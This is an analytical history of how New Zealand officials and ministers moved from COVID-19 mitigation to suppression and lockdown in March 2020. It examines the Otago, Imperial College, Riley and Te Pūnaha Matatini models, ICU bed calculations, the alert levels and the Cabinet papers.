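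Wilson and Baker had sent these numbers to the ministry two days earlier. RNZ's figures for an epidemic without measures match their results for an R0 of 2.0, and its figures for mitigation match those for an R0 of 1.5. The only discrepancy is in the number of hospital patients under mitigation. RNZ printed it as "92,000 and 600", presumably meaning 92,600, while the Otago report gives 92,541.

Both of Wilson and Baker's scenarios, however, were for uncontrolled spread, with two values of R0, as the ministry had asked. Whoever drew up the A3 seems to have used the result for a less infectious virus to represent an epidemic slowed by public health measures.

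In the model, the two are equivalent if the measures cut transmission by a quarter and stay in place throughout. But nobody had worked out which measures would achieve that, or whether people would keep to them for so long. If the true R0 was 2.5, the top of the World Health Organization's range, a cut of a quarter would reduce it only to about 1.9, and the "mitigated" epidemic would be nearly as large as the one the A3 showed with no measures.

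It is not clear who made this substitution. When the McGuinness Institute asked about the A3 in 2024, the department replied in *Official Information Act request relating to clarification about an All of Government* (2024) that it could not trace the document's history. After consulting other agencies, it concluded that its own staff had neither created the A3 nor put it on the government's covid-19 website. It did not find a longer report that the page might have belonged to.

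### Patients and bed-days

If each of the 19,400 projected patients stayed in intensive care for 10 days, they would need 194,000 days of care in total. With 249 beds, hospitals would take about 780 days, or more than two years, to provide it, even if patients arrived at a steady rate and nobody else in the country needed intensive care.

| Beds | Days to treat 19,400 patients (no measures) | Days to treat 14,400 patients (mitigation) |
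|---|---|---|
| 153 | 1,268 | 941 |
| 249 | 779 | 578 |
| 563 | 345 | 256 |

Ten days is a round number chosen for the example. With the Italian average of 15 days, every figure in the table would be 50% larger.

Patients would not arrive at an even rate, so the peak matters more to a hospital than the total. The simplest SEIR model gives a rough estimate of the peak. With a stay of 10 days and the Otago figures for severity, an epidemic with an R0 of 2.0 would fill about 2,200 ICU beds at its peak, and one with an R0 of 1.5 about 900. Mitigation would therefore cut the total number of ICU patients by only a quarter but the peak by almost 60 per cent, so comparing only the totals would underestimate how much flattening the curve could help. Even so, 900 patients would be more than three times the 249 beds in the inventory, and far more than the 563 spaces that hospitals could find by reorganising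 completely.

This calculation uses the ministry's optimistic inputs, under which about 0.44 per cent of infected people need intensive care. New Zealand newspapers were using 5 per cent. The Herald calculated that the system could be overwhelmed by about 4,660 cases, 5 per cent of which would fill 233 beds. Newsroom, a news site, put the limit at 3,500 simultaneous cases. At the ministry's rate, 233 beds would be enough for about 53,000 infected people at once.

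An epidemic that doubles every five days would cover the difference between 4,660 cases and 53,000 in about 18 days. Even without knowing the exact share of severe cases or number of beds, officials could see that hospitals would run out of room in an uncontrolled epidemic. They needed those figures to judge how soon that would happen and how strong the controls would have to be.

### The Imperial College study

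Researchers overseas had just reached a similar conclusion about much larger countries. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published a study comparing ways of controlling covid-19 in Britain and the United States. Daalder (2020) described the study for Newsroom's readers in New Zealand in *That is the only way to prevent risk of mass death*.

The Imperial team estimated that, with no controls, 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Demand for critical care beds would exceed supply as early as the second week of April, and would peak at more than 30 times the maximum supply in both countries.

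The team then tested several forms of mitigation. In the most effective, people with symptoms isolated themselves, half of the affected households quarantined voluntarily and everyone over 70 reduced their contacts. These measures would last three months, according to a caption to the study's chart of critical care beds, reproduced in the Otago Daily Times' *ICU overload risks 'thousands' more NZ deaths*. They would reduce peak demand for health care by about two thirds and deaths by half. Even so, 250,000 people would die in Britain, and critical care units would need eight times as many beds as they could provide in a surge.

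Suppression required much stricter controls. The whole population would have to cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75 per cent, and contacts at work by 25 per cent. All schools and most universities would close. Demand for critical care would then stay within capacity, and British deaths might be as low as 20,000. But the researchers expected the virus to rebound quickly if the controls were lifted, so they would have to last until there was a vaccine, possibly 18 months or more.

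To make this more bearable, they suggested that the government could lift the restrictions on schools and social contact when the number of intensive care cases in Britain fell below 50, and bring them back when it reached 100. Daalder reported that this would mean about two months of restrictions followed by one month without, repeated for one to two years.

The study reached the prime minister's chief science adviser overnight, and Ashley Bloomfield, the director-general of health, spoke about it to reporters on 18 March. According to the NZ Herald, he said officials had been talking about flattening the peak, but "you are still likely to exceed your health system capacity". He now favoured a series of small peaks spread over a long period. To keep patient numbers within capacity, the government would tighten controls as cases rose and ease them as cases fell.

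That plan would have been difficult to run in New Zealand. Scaled to the country's population, the Imperial triggers would have been about eight intensive care cases to impose restrictions and four to lift them. With numbers that small, a single infected family could have changed national policy. People also become critically ill a week or more after infection, so by the time the eighth patient reached intensive care, many more people would already have had the virus.

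The study still had a strong influence. INGSA's *Ministry of Health publishes mathematical models for a range of preventative measures* (2020), an entry in a record of pandemic policies kept by a network of government science advisers, describes it as "particularly significant" for the alert levels New Zealand introduced later that week and for the speed of its lockdown.

On 18 March, "suppression" had two meanings in Wellington. Bloomfield's small peaks, like the A3's infections hovering around capacity, would keep hospitals close to their limit for a year or more, whereas the Cabinet committee wanted to prevent widespread outbreaks altogether. Officials were still preparing for the influenza plan's Manage It phase, in which hospitals would ration admissions during a large epidemic.

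### Riley's case against using the spare beds

Steven Riley, another Imperial College researcher, compared these two forms of suppression in *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19 ...* (Riley, 2020), a short paper dated 16 March for SPI-M, a group of modellers who advised the British government. He argued that a country gains nothing by letting infections rise until its intensive care units are busy.

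His argument depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, which must be 1 for infections to hold steady at any level, high or low. Riley described a policy of "deliberate flattening", in which a government switches strict controls on and off so that critical care units stay about half full. The reproduction number then averages 1 over the whole cycle. Under "ongoing containment", it averages just below 1, and intensive care never has more than a few covid-19 patients. People have to reduce their contacts by almost the same amount in both cases, so Riley reasoned that 18 months with many infections could not be cheaper than 18 months with few. A government that began with containment could also change policy later.

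Population immunity, the usual argument for accepting more infections, builds up too slowly to help when there are few beds. Suppose New Zealand had kept half of its 249 beds full of covid-19 patients for 18 months, with each patient staying 10 days. If 0.44 per cent of infected people needed intensive care, about 31 per cent of the population would have caught the virus by the end. If 1 per cent needed it, 14 per cent would have caught the virus, and if 5 per cent did, only 3 per cent. All three results are below the herd immunity threshold, which is 50 per cent with an R0 of 2.0.

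Riley had set out the case against mitigation itself a week earlier, in a note he attached to the paper. He used a simple model of 66 million people, roughly the population of Britain, with an R0 of 2.0. He assumed 1 per cent of infected people would die if they could get critical care and 5 per cent if they could not.

| Outcome after 18 months | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 53.2 million | 2.65 million |
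| Mitigation that goes to plan | 34.9 million | 1.74 million |
| Mitigation that fails | 9.2 million | 446,000 |
| Ongoing containment | 274,000 | 2,670 |

Mitigation goes to plan only if people keep mixing while the hospitals are full. Riley thought this very unlikely, because people had greatly reduced their contacts during outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola. In a mitigated epidemic, each case might infect 1.3 others, and a further cut of 23 per cent would bring this to 1. If frightened people made that cut themselves, infections would hold steady at a level that kept critical care full. The epidemic would last the full 18 months, and the country would end with little more than a quarter of the immunity it needed. Fewer people would die than if mitigation had gone to plan, but many times more than under containment, and the economy would suffer about as much as under containment.

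The death tolls depend heavily on the assumed death rate among untreated patients. With a death rate of 1 per cent throughout, an uncontrolled epidemic in Riley's model would kill 532,000 people, close to the Imperial team's 510,000. His toll is higher than theirs almost entirely because he raised the rate to 5 per cent once the beds were full, a figure he estimated from the share of patients who needed ventilators. The Otago projections included no such increase, because CovidSIM applies the same death rate however crowded the hospitals are.

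Riley acknowledged that his model left out age and geography. Very strict distancing for older people might prevent many of the deaths, but he doubted that a government could do this fairly, since the death rate was close to 1 per cent even among people in their fifties. He also did not calculate any economic costs. He inferred that containment would be no more expensive from the reproduction number alone, and made this claim subject to a proper economic analysis.

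The argument also leaves out the difficulty of getting infections down to a low level. A country with a large epidemic must first hold the reproduction number well below 1 for weeks or months, which takes stricter controls than keeping infections steady. Britain faced that task in mid-March, while New Zealand, with 20 confirmed cases and no evidence of community spread, was already much closer to a low level. Riley's reasoning therefore suited New Zealand better than Britain, the country he wrote it for, although the committee's minute does not mention his paper.

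Much depended on whether New Zealand had many undetected cases beyond those 20. Baker told Newsroom that the country could still contain the virus, and that he saw a case for "a full suppression approach for the next month or so" while it expanded testing. He suggested bringing the spring school holidays forward and having everyone start working from home. After a month, he said, the country might find that it had no community spread or had caught all the cases.

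## 19 to 25 March: from the alert levels to lockdown

New Zealand had 20 confirmed cases when ministers chose suppression on 18 March, and 189 when the lockdown began a week later. In between, the government closed the border, introduced a four-level alert system and moved the country from level 2 to level 4 in four days.

| Date | Confirmed cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 20 | Ministers agree to close the border to foreigners |
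| 19 March | 28 | The border closes |
| 20 March | 39 | Officials recommend Alert Level 2 for up to 30 days |
| 21 March | 52 | Ardern announces the alert levels and puts the country at Level 2 |
| 22 March | 66 | Officials are investigating seven cases with no overseas travel |
| 23 March | 102 | Cabinet agrees to Level 3 that day and Level 4 within 48 hours |
| 24 March | 142 | First full day of Level 3 |
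| 25 March | 189 | Level 4 begins at 11.59 pm |

Confirmed cases doubled about every two days that week, but that rate does not show how fast the virus was spreading within the country. Most people who tested positive had caught it abroad. Doctors were also finding more cases because they had recently gained more discretion over whom to test.

### Closing the border

The border closure began as a way to flatten the curve. On 12 March Juliet Gerrard, the prime minister's chief science adviser, wrote to Ardern about the risk of importing cases. In the letter, which her office later released, she said that border controls delay epidemics rather than prevent them, and that the WHO did not recommend closures. But New Zealand had been restricting travel from a few "hotspots", and there were now almost too many to manage.

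Gerrard attached three drawings. The first two make up the "flatten the curve" chart. In the third, the country delays the arrival of cases and uses the time to increase what its health system can handle. She thought the value of a closure depended on how much the system could improve in that time, and listed contact tracing first among the improvements.

Ministers approved the closure six days later. Peter Crabtree, who led the government's covid-19 strategy team, recalled "an emerging view that the border needed to be closed as soon as possible" in *Captaining a Team of 5 Million* (Cameron, 2020), a Princeton University case study based on interviews in Wellington. By then the committee had also chosen suppression, and a closed border was more useful for suppression than for mitigation.

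New Zealanders could still come home, and many did. By 20 March almost 8,000 people or households were self-isolating. The government had nowhere to quarantine so many arrivals. Nippert wrote in *Days from Disaster*, in the Weekend Herald, that emptying every prison and using the cells would have provided beds for only half of one week's arrivals in late March.

### How officials drew up the alert levels

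At the meeting on 18 March, Ardern asked for a system of alert levels similar to the six-level scale for volcanic activity used by GeoNet, the government's geological monitoring service. New Zealanders knew that scale from the eruption of Whakaari/White Island a few months earlier. Gerrard had also shown her DORSCON, Singapore's colour-coded scale for disease outbreaks.

Clinton Watson, an analyst in Crabtree's team, developed the framework. He had been a science counsellor at the New Zealand embassy in Beijing, but was on holiday when Wuhan went into lockdown and could not return to China. In early March he had listed the scenarios that should trigger particular responses, because he had concluded that covid-19 was too big a problem for the influenza plan. He turned this list into four levels in two days. He told Cameron that he and Crabtree had skipped the usual consultation between departments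 because there was no time.

The first version, dated 20 March, set out these triggers and measures:

| Level | Trigger | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The disease is contained, with a heightened risk of imported cases, or a few cases among travellers and their households | Border checks, contact tracing, self-isolation, no large gatherings |
| 2 | The disease is contained but the risk is growing, with more imported or household cases, or a single cluster | Maximum border controls, less domestic travel, people at high risk advised to stay home |
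| 3 | The disease is increasingly hard to contain, with community transmission or several clusters | Schools and public venues closed, other ways of working required, non-urgent hospital treatment deferred |
| 4 | The disease is not contained, and transmission is sustained and intensive | Everyone told to stay home, only essential businesses open, possible rationing |

The public version, the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand COVID-19 Alert Levels*, said that the country could move up and down the levels and that regions could be at different levels. Under the influenza plan, by contrast, the country moved in one direction, from keeping the virus out to managing a large epidemic. The alert levels allowed a government to tighten restrictions, bring an outbreak under control and then relax the restrictions.

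The triggers of 20 March concern only the spread of the virus. Three days later, officials gave Cabinet a longer list of reasons to move from Level 3 to Level 4, including a health sector "under pressure", difficulty with contact tracing and people ignoring the rules. They added that not all the conditions had to be met, so Cabinet did not have to wait until hospitals were under pressure, which would have meant acting late. Around the same time, Bloomfield told the NZ Herald that the reason for moving to Levels 3 and 4 would be to avoid overloading the health system, including intensive care.

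In the first version, Level 4 was also partly a plan for coping with failure. The column on daily life lists a "significant number of deaths" among the effects of Level 4. The measures include sending patients home, or to special covid-19 clinics, when they would normally have gone into hospital. Hospitals would have done something similar in the Manage It phase of the influenza plan. Yet the government moved to Level 4 before anyone in New Zealand had died of covid-19, in the hope of avoiding an epidemic that severe.

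### The "least regrets" advice of 20 March

Ministers received the alert levels on 20 March with a short paper, *COVID-19 – Current State, Trajectories and Interventions*, which the Office of the Prime Minister later released. Its four signatories were Gerrard; Bloomfield; Brook Barrington, who headed the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet; and John Ombler, who ran the response across government.

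They wrote that they did not know whether the virus was spreading in the community. Every confirmed case was a traveller or a close household contact of one, but they cited international advice that the country might be missing nine cases for each one it found. If so, the 39 confirmed cases meant about 390 infections in total.

On the other hand, the country had no seriously ill patients with covid-19 pneumonia, which the signatories noted generally takes two to three weeks to develop after infection. The lack of such patients was therefore some evidence against a large hidden outbreak in February, but gave little information about infections since the first week of March.

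They recommended moving fully to Level 2 for up to 30 days at first, and closing schools to pupils for the last week of term so that teachers could prepare for remote lessons. They based this on a "least regrets" approach, meaning that ministers should act early if in doubt, to avoid needing tighter restrictions later. If the measures worked, the country might return to Level 1.

It is debatable whether Level 2 was the choice of least regret. Officials told Cabinet three days later that an established epidemic would double every five days, which means it would grow 64-fold in 30 days. If there were 390 infections and Level 2 had done nothing to slow their spread, about 25,000 people would have caught the virus in that time. Level 2 would probably have slowed the spread somewhat, and ministers could have raised the level at any time. But under the officials' triggers, the country would not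 move to Level 3 until it had community transmission or several clusters, and by then the virus would already have been spreading.

The signatories also expected that a warning about Level 3 would cause alarm, stockpiling and travel within the country, but thought rumours would do more harm if the government said nothing. They advised telling people about the stricter measures while making clear that these were "not required now".

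Ardern announced the system on Saturday 21 March. John Walsh, who ran the government's covid-19 communications, told Cameron that the table had helped people understand how serious the situation was. It also prepared them for a lockdown that most of them probably did not expect to begin within days.

### The Cabinet paper of 23 March

By the time Cabinet met on Monday, officials thought it "highly likely" that the virus was spreading in the community. In the paper released by the Office of the Prime Minister, they reported cases in 16 of the 20 health districts. Seven recent cases had no history of overseas travel. Another seven had attended a conference in Queenstown from 9 to 13 March that drew cattle farmers from around the world. Contact tracers eventually linked more than three dozen cases to the conference.

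Officials rejected mitigation in one sentence, writing that flattening the curve "would still overwhelm our health system" and could cause many deaths, as in Italy. The government had "therefore adopted a 'suppression' strategy" to prevent widespread outbreaks and reverse any that occurred.

Officials described the purpose of this strategy in several ways. In one paragraph, they wrote that ministers would tighten and loosen the alert levels so that the epidemic never exceeded the health system's capacity. This was close to the series of small peaks that Bloomfield had described the week before. In another, they valued delay because more people would be vaccinated before catching the virus. But in the case for Level 4, they wrote that the main objective was now to stop community transmission, "rather than simply slowing the spread".

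Breaking every chain of transmission would eliminate the virus from the country, but officials did not say so when they described the strategy, and they set no target of zero cases. In a report to the ministry with the same date, Wilson and colleagues on the University of Otago team were already referring to New Zealand's "current eradication strategy", and they modelled what would happen if it failed.

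The only figure for epidemic growth in the argument for lockdown was that cases would double every five days. Officials did not say where it came from. The ministry team later assumed 4.4 days between a case and the cases it causes. On that assumption, doubling every five days means that each infected person infects about 1.8 others. That is below the WHO's range of 2.0 to 2.5, so an uncontrolled epidemic might have grown faster. According to Nippert, a report for Cabinet in mid-April gave the doubling time for uncontrolled spread as about three days.

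Officials set out the strategy, the state of the outbreak and the case for each level without giving a value for R0, a count of intensive care beds or a forecast of infections, hospital patients or deaths. The five annexes cover the steps at Level 3, transport restrictions, legal powers, cases by region and essential services, and none is about modelling. The transport annex is detailed enough to propose that bus passengers board by the rear door and leave the front row empty. The government withheld four pages of annexes as legally privileged.

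The paper therefore gave Cabinet the conclusion that hospitals would be overwhelmed, but not the calculation behind it. Ministers on the covid-19 committee had noted the A3 on mitigation and suppression five days earlier, so they had seen some projections. Ministers who relied on the paper alone had the example of Italy as evidence.

A rough calculation from the officials' figures suggests they might have had little time to act. If there were nine missed infections for each of the 66 cases in the paper, about 660 people had the virus. If that number doubled every five days, it would pass the Herald's limit of 4,660 cases in about two weeks and reach 53,000, the limit implied by the ministry's lower estimate of severe illness, in about a month. Both estimates are probably too short, because many of the 66 were travellers who were already in isolation.

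Officials recommended moving to Level 3 at 11.59 that night, but they thought it was unlikely to break the chain of transmission and called Level 4 "inevitable in the near future". They argued that spending less time at Level 3 would lower the chance of sustained community transmission and might shorten the time needed at Level 4.

The officials proposed at least four weeks at Level 4, without explaining how they chose that figure. Four weeks is twice the longest incubation period in the WHO's range, which is long enough for a person infected just before the lockdown to fall ill, and for anyone they infected at home early in their illness to fall ill too. The officials did not think the country could sustain a national Level 4 for long.

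They were also not ready to start it, because they still had to settle the legal powers, the list of essential services and the economic support, and they worried that a jump straight from Level 2 would confuse people. Most of the paper deals with Level 3.

The officials expected "real harm", with people losing jobs and businesses and unable to pay their bills. They warned of family violence and of overcrowding in some Pacific households. They noted that about 4 per cent of Māori had died in the 1918 influenza pandemic, roughly seven times the rate among other New Zealanders, and that earlier pandemic responses had failed to protect Māori. The officials were preparing to tell almost the whole population to stay home, but they wrote under the standard heading for human rights, gender and disability that there were no implications.

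### Cabinet's decision

Cabinet went further than officials had formally recommended. They had asked it to agree to Level 3 and to "note" that Level 4 was inevitable. According to the minute, ministers agreed in principle to move to Level 4 as soon as practicable, within 48 hours at the latest, for an initial four weeks. They also decided to freeze rents and evictions during Level 4. Officials had seen no need to recall Parliament before its next sitting on 31 March, but the minute records that it would sit on 25 March.

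Ardern announced the decision that afternoon. RNZ's *Moves that will 'literally save lives' among developments for 23 March* (2020) reported that the full lockdown would start at 11.59 pm on Wednesday 25 March. The government declared a national state of emergency that day on the advice of officials, who doubted that other laws gave enough power to enforce Level 4.

Shaun Hendy, the physicist who directed Te Pūnaha Matatini, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *NZ coronavirus lockdown*. He argued that less contact between people would slow the virus and give the testing and tracing teams a good chance of "containing and stamping out the disease". Gerrard later told Nippert that the government would not have had the "social licence" to lock down earlier, and that locking down later would have been too late.

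### What moved ministers

Ardern has said the government abandoned mitigation because of hospital capacity. In an Associated Press interview carried by The Hindu in December 2020, she said it had first aimed to flatten the curve because hardly anyone thought elimination was possible. Then her chief science adviser brought her a graph with a line for hospital capacity, and New Zealand's flattened curve "wasn't sitting under that line".

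It is not clear which graph this was. The third drawing in Gerrard's letter of 12 March made the opposite point, that delay could help the health system cope. The charts she gave ministers from 10 to 25 March compare cases and deaths in different countries. The graph may have come from Te Pūnaha Matatini. Hendy (2022) writes in *Integrating Science into Policy* that his team sent modelling to the government through Gerrard's office in mid-March. The modelling examined how far rolling restrictions could break the epidemic into waves.

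Nippert reports that in mid-March a senior medical official gave a private meeting of investors another projection, in which a sustained outbreak might infect 20 per cent of the population and kill as many as 14,000 people. That would be about 1.4 per cent of those infected. The worse Otago scenario had fewer deaths, almost 11,000, from more than four times as many infections. Modellers and officials disagreed widely about how the epidemic would unfold, but both projections implied more deaths than New Zealand had suffered in the 1918 pandemic.

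Ardern's values also limited the options. Ian Town, the Ministry of Health's chief science adviser, told Cameron that she had ruled out herd immunity "very early on" and that this was "a values-based decision". This seems to conflict with her support for flattening the curve on 14 March, since mitigation also ends with immunity in the population. Ardern, however, regarded herd immunity and flattening the curve as separate options. She may have thought of flattening the curve as a way to protect people without considering how many would still catch the virus. If so, the projections would have mattered because they showed her that she could not keep her earlier promise through mitigation.

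The Imperial College study helped officials reach the same conclusion. In a statement of 31 March, printed in Scoop's *COVID-19 Modelling Provides A Clear Warning Of Consequences*, the ministry called the study "particularly significant" for the alert levels and the speed of the lockdown. By then the lockdown was under way and the ministry was defending it. But around 19 March, before the decision, Morton, the Herald's science reporter, had quoted Bloomfield as calling the study "very critical" to the country's change of approach.

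The study's influence on the alert levels is clearer in their purpose than in their design. Watson had started to match scenarios with responses before the Imperial team published, and the format came from volcano alerts and from Singapore. The levels shared the study's idea of tightening and loosening controls to protect hospitals. The Cabinet paper justifies the move to Level 4 with New Zealand's own cases and the weakness of Level 3. The Imperial study supports that reasoning, since only its strictest controls kept patient numbers within capacity, but officials did not cite the results when they made the case.

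Other countries feature more prominently in the Cabinet paper than any model does. Officials wrote that New Zealand had a short time to follow a path like Singapore's and avoid one like Europe's. Gerrard's charts showed the same contrast. On 23 March, Singapore, which has slightly more people than New Zealand, had 432 cases and two deaths in the charts. Taiwan, which has almost five times as many people as New Zealand, had 153 cases and two deaths, while Britain had 5,018 cases and 233 deaths. Gerrard told Nippert that things could have been very different "if we hadn't been watching Italy on TV".

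But Singapore and Taiwan had relied on testing, tracing and quarantine, and neither had ordered a national lockdown. The precedent for Level 4 was Wuhan. "Lockdown worked in Wuhan," Crabtree told Cameron, adding that New Zealand was lucky to have been able to watch it.

**Weak testing and tracing** help to explain why New Zealand wanted Singapore's results but used measures closer to Wuhan's. Contact tracers had been over their limit since 17 March, and case numbers had since grown several times over. A lockdown can make up for a shortage of tracers because each case has fewer contacts to trace. Officials told Cabinet that ministers would need to be "especially confident" about testing, tracing and quarantine at any alert level. Ministers were evidently uneasy about testing. The Cabinet Office reissued the minute to add that they had sought "constant reassurance" that testing was adequate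 and meeting their expectations.

There is less evidence that doctors or business leaders changed the decision. Bryan Betty, medical director of the college of general practitioners, had advised the government since January. He later recalled to Nippert that in late March he thought the country had "7-10 days to go before the situation got out of control", but he did not say what he had told ministers at the time. Some companies had acted before the government. Vodafone had about 1,500 staff work from home in a trial on 12 March, because its sister company in Italy had warned it what was coming. Cameron found that prominent business leaders supported Ardern's rejection of herd immunity. Their support would have made a lockdown politically easier, but it does not show that they pushed her into it.

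In May 2020 Ardern told Giovannetti that the science had never determined exactly what to do or when (*Covid-19, crisis and transformation*, 2020). "There was a lot of judgement applied there," she said. This fits the documents from the week of the lockdown. The projections gave ministers a reason to reject mitigation, but could not show which day to close the country. The timing depended more on the first cases with no link to travel. Around 19 March three Te Pūnaha Matatini modellers had told Morton that the country should prepare to close schools, universities and non-essential workplaces if a single such case appeared.

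### The local models and the date of the decision

Some of the best-known New Zealand projections came too late to influence the decision of 23 March.

| Date | Model or report | Available before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | First Otago report | Yes |
| 16 March | Otago projections by age | Yes |
| Mid-March | Te Pūnaha Matatini modelling sent through Gerrard's office | Yes |
| 21 to 23 March | Early Te Pūnaha Matatini figures in the NZ Herald | Yes |
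| 23 March | Otago report on the failure of eradication | Same day |
| 25 March | Te Pūnaha Matatini report on suppression and mitigation | No |
| 26 March | Final Otago report | No |

Hendy wrote in a March 2021 Newsroom column that his team had built its first model in the second week of March 2020, and that it was very similar to Otago's. He presented a plan for further modelling to his centre's advisory board on 17 March. He told the NZ Herald that, on early figures, an uncontrolled epidemic would need about ten times as many intensive care beds as the country had and might kill 60,000 people, compared with 10,000 under strong measures. On the morning of 23 March he said on national television that thousands of lives depended on what Cabinet decided that day.

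Ministers could therefore have known about the local projections from reports, officials or the news. It is less clear whether they had the Otago report of 23 March before they made the decision. RNZ (2020) said on 31 March that the ministry had received it "last week", which could mean the day of the decision or several days after it. Te Pūnaha Matatini's full report, which estimated up to 80,000 deaths, came out later. The bibliography of *Models and numbers* (2021) dates it to 25 March, the day the lockdown began, with a revision on 30 March.

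The ministry's statement of 31 March listed a "University of Auckland report" among the key sources for its advice. If this was the report of 25 March, it could have informed advice during the lockdown but not the decision to begin it. If the ministry meant the modelling from mid-March, Hendy's team had a part in the decision before it had any formal role in the response. Officials set up a modelling group only in late March, to help them manage the large outbreak they still thought possible.

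## 23 to 31 March: the Otago and Te Pūnaha Matatini models

In the three days around the lockdown decision, modellers finished three reports on the possible effects of covid-19 in New Zealand. On 23 March the University of Otago team estimated up to 14,400 deaths, and the next day it estimated 27,600 in a worst case. On 25 March researchers at Te Pūnaha Matatini estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill more than 80,000 people. The teams used similar equations, and their results differ mainly because they made different assumptions about how many infected people would need a hospital bed or die.

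### The Otago report of 23 March

Wilson and colleagues wrote their report to show the ministry what might happen if the "current eradication strategy" failed. They reran CovidSIM with inputs quite different from those of a week earlier.

| Input | 16 March | 23 March | Basis for the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 | Values from an earlier study of contact tracing |
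| Infected people who fall sick | 82% | 67% | The Imperial College study |
| Sick people who need hospital | 3% | 1% | Five times the model's default for seasonal influenza |
| Hospital patients who need intensive care | 15% | 25% | A large Chinese study |
| Sick people who die | 0.25% | 0.45% | The bottom of the WHO's range |

The hospitalisation rate had the weakest basis. The researchers took the influenza default of 0.2 per cent, multiplied it by five because covid-19 seemed more severe, and called the result "highly uncertain". British modellers were assuming that 4.4 per cent of all infected people would need hospital care, more than six times the Otago proportion. The Otago team thought such figures might be too high for New Zealand, where people with mild to moderate pneumonia might stay at home during a pandemic.

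The death rate came from a different source, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. In the scenario with the most deaths, 8,000 people need intensive care and 14,400 die, whereas a week earlier the team had projected far more intensive care patients than deaths. Some older patients would die without entering an ICU, but 14,400 deaths equals 45 per cent of the hospital patients in that scenario. If the death rate was about right, the hospital figure was probably too low, and intensive care would have filled sooner than the team calculated.

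The researchers combined each value of R0 with two levels of "general contact reduction". They described a 25 per cent cut as modest and a 50 per cent cut as more intense. Day 1 in the model is 1 April, when the first undetected traveller arrives.

| R0 | Cut in contacts | Deaths in the first year | ICU patients on the worst day | 221 beds full | 442 beds full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% for six months | 2,520 | 145 | Never | Never |
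| 1.5 | 50% for nine months | 7 | 2 | Never | Never |
| 2.5 | 25% for six months | 12,700 | 1,650 | Day 123 | Day 131 |
| 2.5 | 50% for nine months | 8,560 | 937 | Day 305 | Day 321 |
| 3.5 | 25% for six months | 14,400 | 2,800 | Day 92 | Day 98 |
| 3.5 | 50% for nine months | 11,800 | 1,380 | Day 132 | Day 142 |

Wilson and colleagues considered 2.5 the most plausible value of R0. In their summary they gave a range of 8,560 to 14,400 deaths, leaving out the results for an R0 of 1.5. The simulation stops after 365 days, and in the scenario with 8,560 deaths the epidemic peaks in week 50, so many people would die after the count ends. The same is true of both scenarios with an R0 of 1.5, in which the epidemic peaks in the second year.

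CovidSIM's death rate does not rise when hospitals overflow, so these death tolls would have been the same whether New Zealand had no intensive care beds or 3,000. The researchers wrote that in reality the rate would probably rise, as there were signs it had in Italy, but they did not estimate by how much.

### Pushing the peak into the next year

The team also calculated the strength of controls needed to delay the peak until after March 2021, when there might be a vaccine.

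| Controls | R0 of 1.5 | R0 of 2.5 | R0 of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts for six months | Over 21% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Fewer contacts for nine months | Over 16% | Over 53% | Over 71% |
| Isolation of sick people for six months | Over 35% | Not possible | Not possible |
| Isolation of sick people for nine months | Over 30% | Over 91% | Not possible |
| Fewer contacts for nine months, with half of sick people isolated | No cut needed | Over 41% | Over 64% |

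With an R0 of 2.5, even stopping all contacts for six months would not be enough. In the model, one infected traveller still arrives every day, so a new epidemic begins when the controls end on 30 September and has six months to peak, compared with only three if the controls last nine months.

Most of these cuts are smaller than the 60 per cent needed to stop an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 from growing. After a cut of 53 per cent, each case still infects about 1.2 others, so the virus keeps spreading slowly until the controls end, and then spreads quickly. The team was calculating how to postpone an epidemic until a vaccine arrived. Postponement is much easier than ending transmission, but it would still have taken nine months of controls. The researchers doubted that any country could keep up strong measures for that long.

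The cut needed for nine months rises from 16 per cent at the lowest R0 value to 71 per cent at the highest, and nobody had yet measured R0 in New Zealand. Wilson and colleagues thought it might be lower there than elsewhere because the country had a low population density, little crowded public transport and relatively few smokers.

### What doubling the beds would gain

In the scenario with an R0 of 3.5 and 25 per cent fewer contacts, covid-19 patients fill all 221 ICU beds on day 92, which is 1 July. One sick person in 400 needs intensive care, so about 88,000 people are sick that day. An intensive care expert had said that hospitals could double their ICU beds to 442 in "extreme circumstances", but the extra beds would be full on day 98.

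The gain is one doubling time, because the number of sick people doubles in six days at that stage of the epidemic. The general rule during exponential growth is:

days gained = doubling time × log₂(new capacity ÷ old capacity)

Each further six-day delay in running out of beds would have required twice as many new beds as the one before: 221, then 442, then 884. Hospitals had found in their survey that they could provide at most 563 bed spaces, which would have delayed the shortage by about eight days compared with the existing 221. Meeting demand on the worst day would have taken nearly 13 times the existing number of beds.

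Stronger controls would have gained far more time. With the same R0, cutting contacts by 50 per cent instead of 25 per cent moves the day the beds fill from day 92 to day 132. Extra beds also gain more time when the epidemic is slower. Doubling them gains 10 days in that scenario and 16 days in the slowest one, where the beds fill at the end of January, in the New Zealand summer.

The dates are rough because CovidSIM counts a fixed share of everyone currently sick as ICU patients from the first day of their symptoms. In reality, people deteriorate over a week or more, so ICU beds would fill somewhat later than the model shows.

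### The worst case of 24 March

The ministry then asked for a worst case. *Potential Worse Case Health Impacts from the COVID-19 Pandemic for New Zealand* (Wilson, 2020) started from the scenario with 14,400 deaths and changed several inputs, as agreed between Wilson and Ian Town at the ministry.

| | 23 March | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| Infected arrivals | 1 a day from 1 April | 10 a day from 1 March |
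| 25% cut in contacts | Six months | Two months |
| Seasonal variation in R0 | 25% | 50% |
| Sick people who need hospital | 1% | 4.4% |
| Sick people who die | 0.45% | 0.83% |
| **Results** | | |
| People who fall sick | 3.20 million | 3.32 million |
| Needing hospital | 32,000 | 146,000 |
| Needing intensive care | 8,000 | 36,600 |
| Deaths | 14,400 | 27,600 |

In this scenario the virus spreads undetected for a month, then people reduce their contacts for two months before they "give up". All the changes to how the virus spreads add only 4 per cent to the number of sick people, because with an R0 of 3.5 nearly everyone catches the virus in either scenario. The model assumes that 67 per cent of infected people develop symptoms, so no more than 3.35 million people can fall sick.

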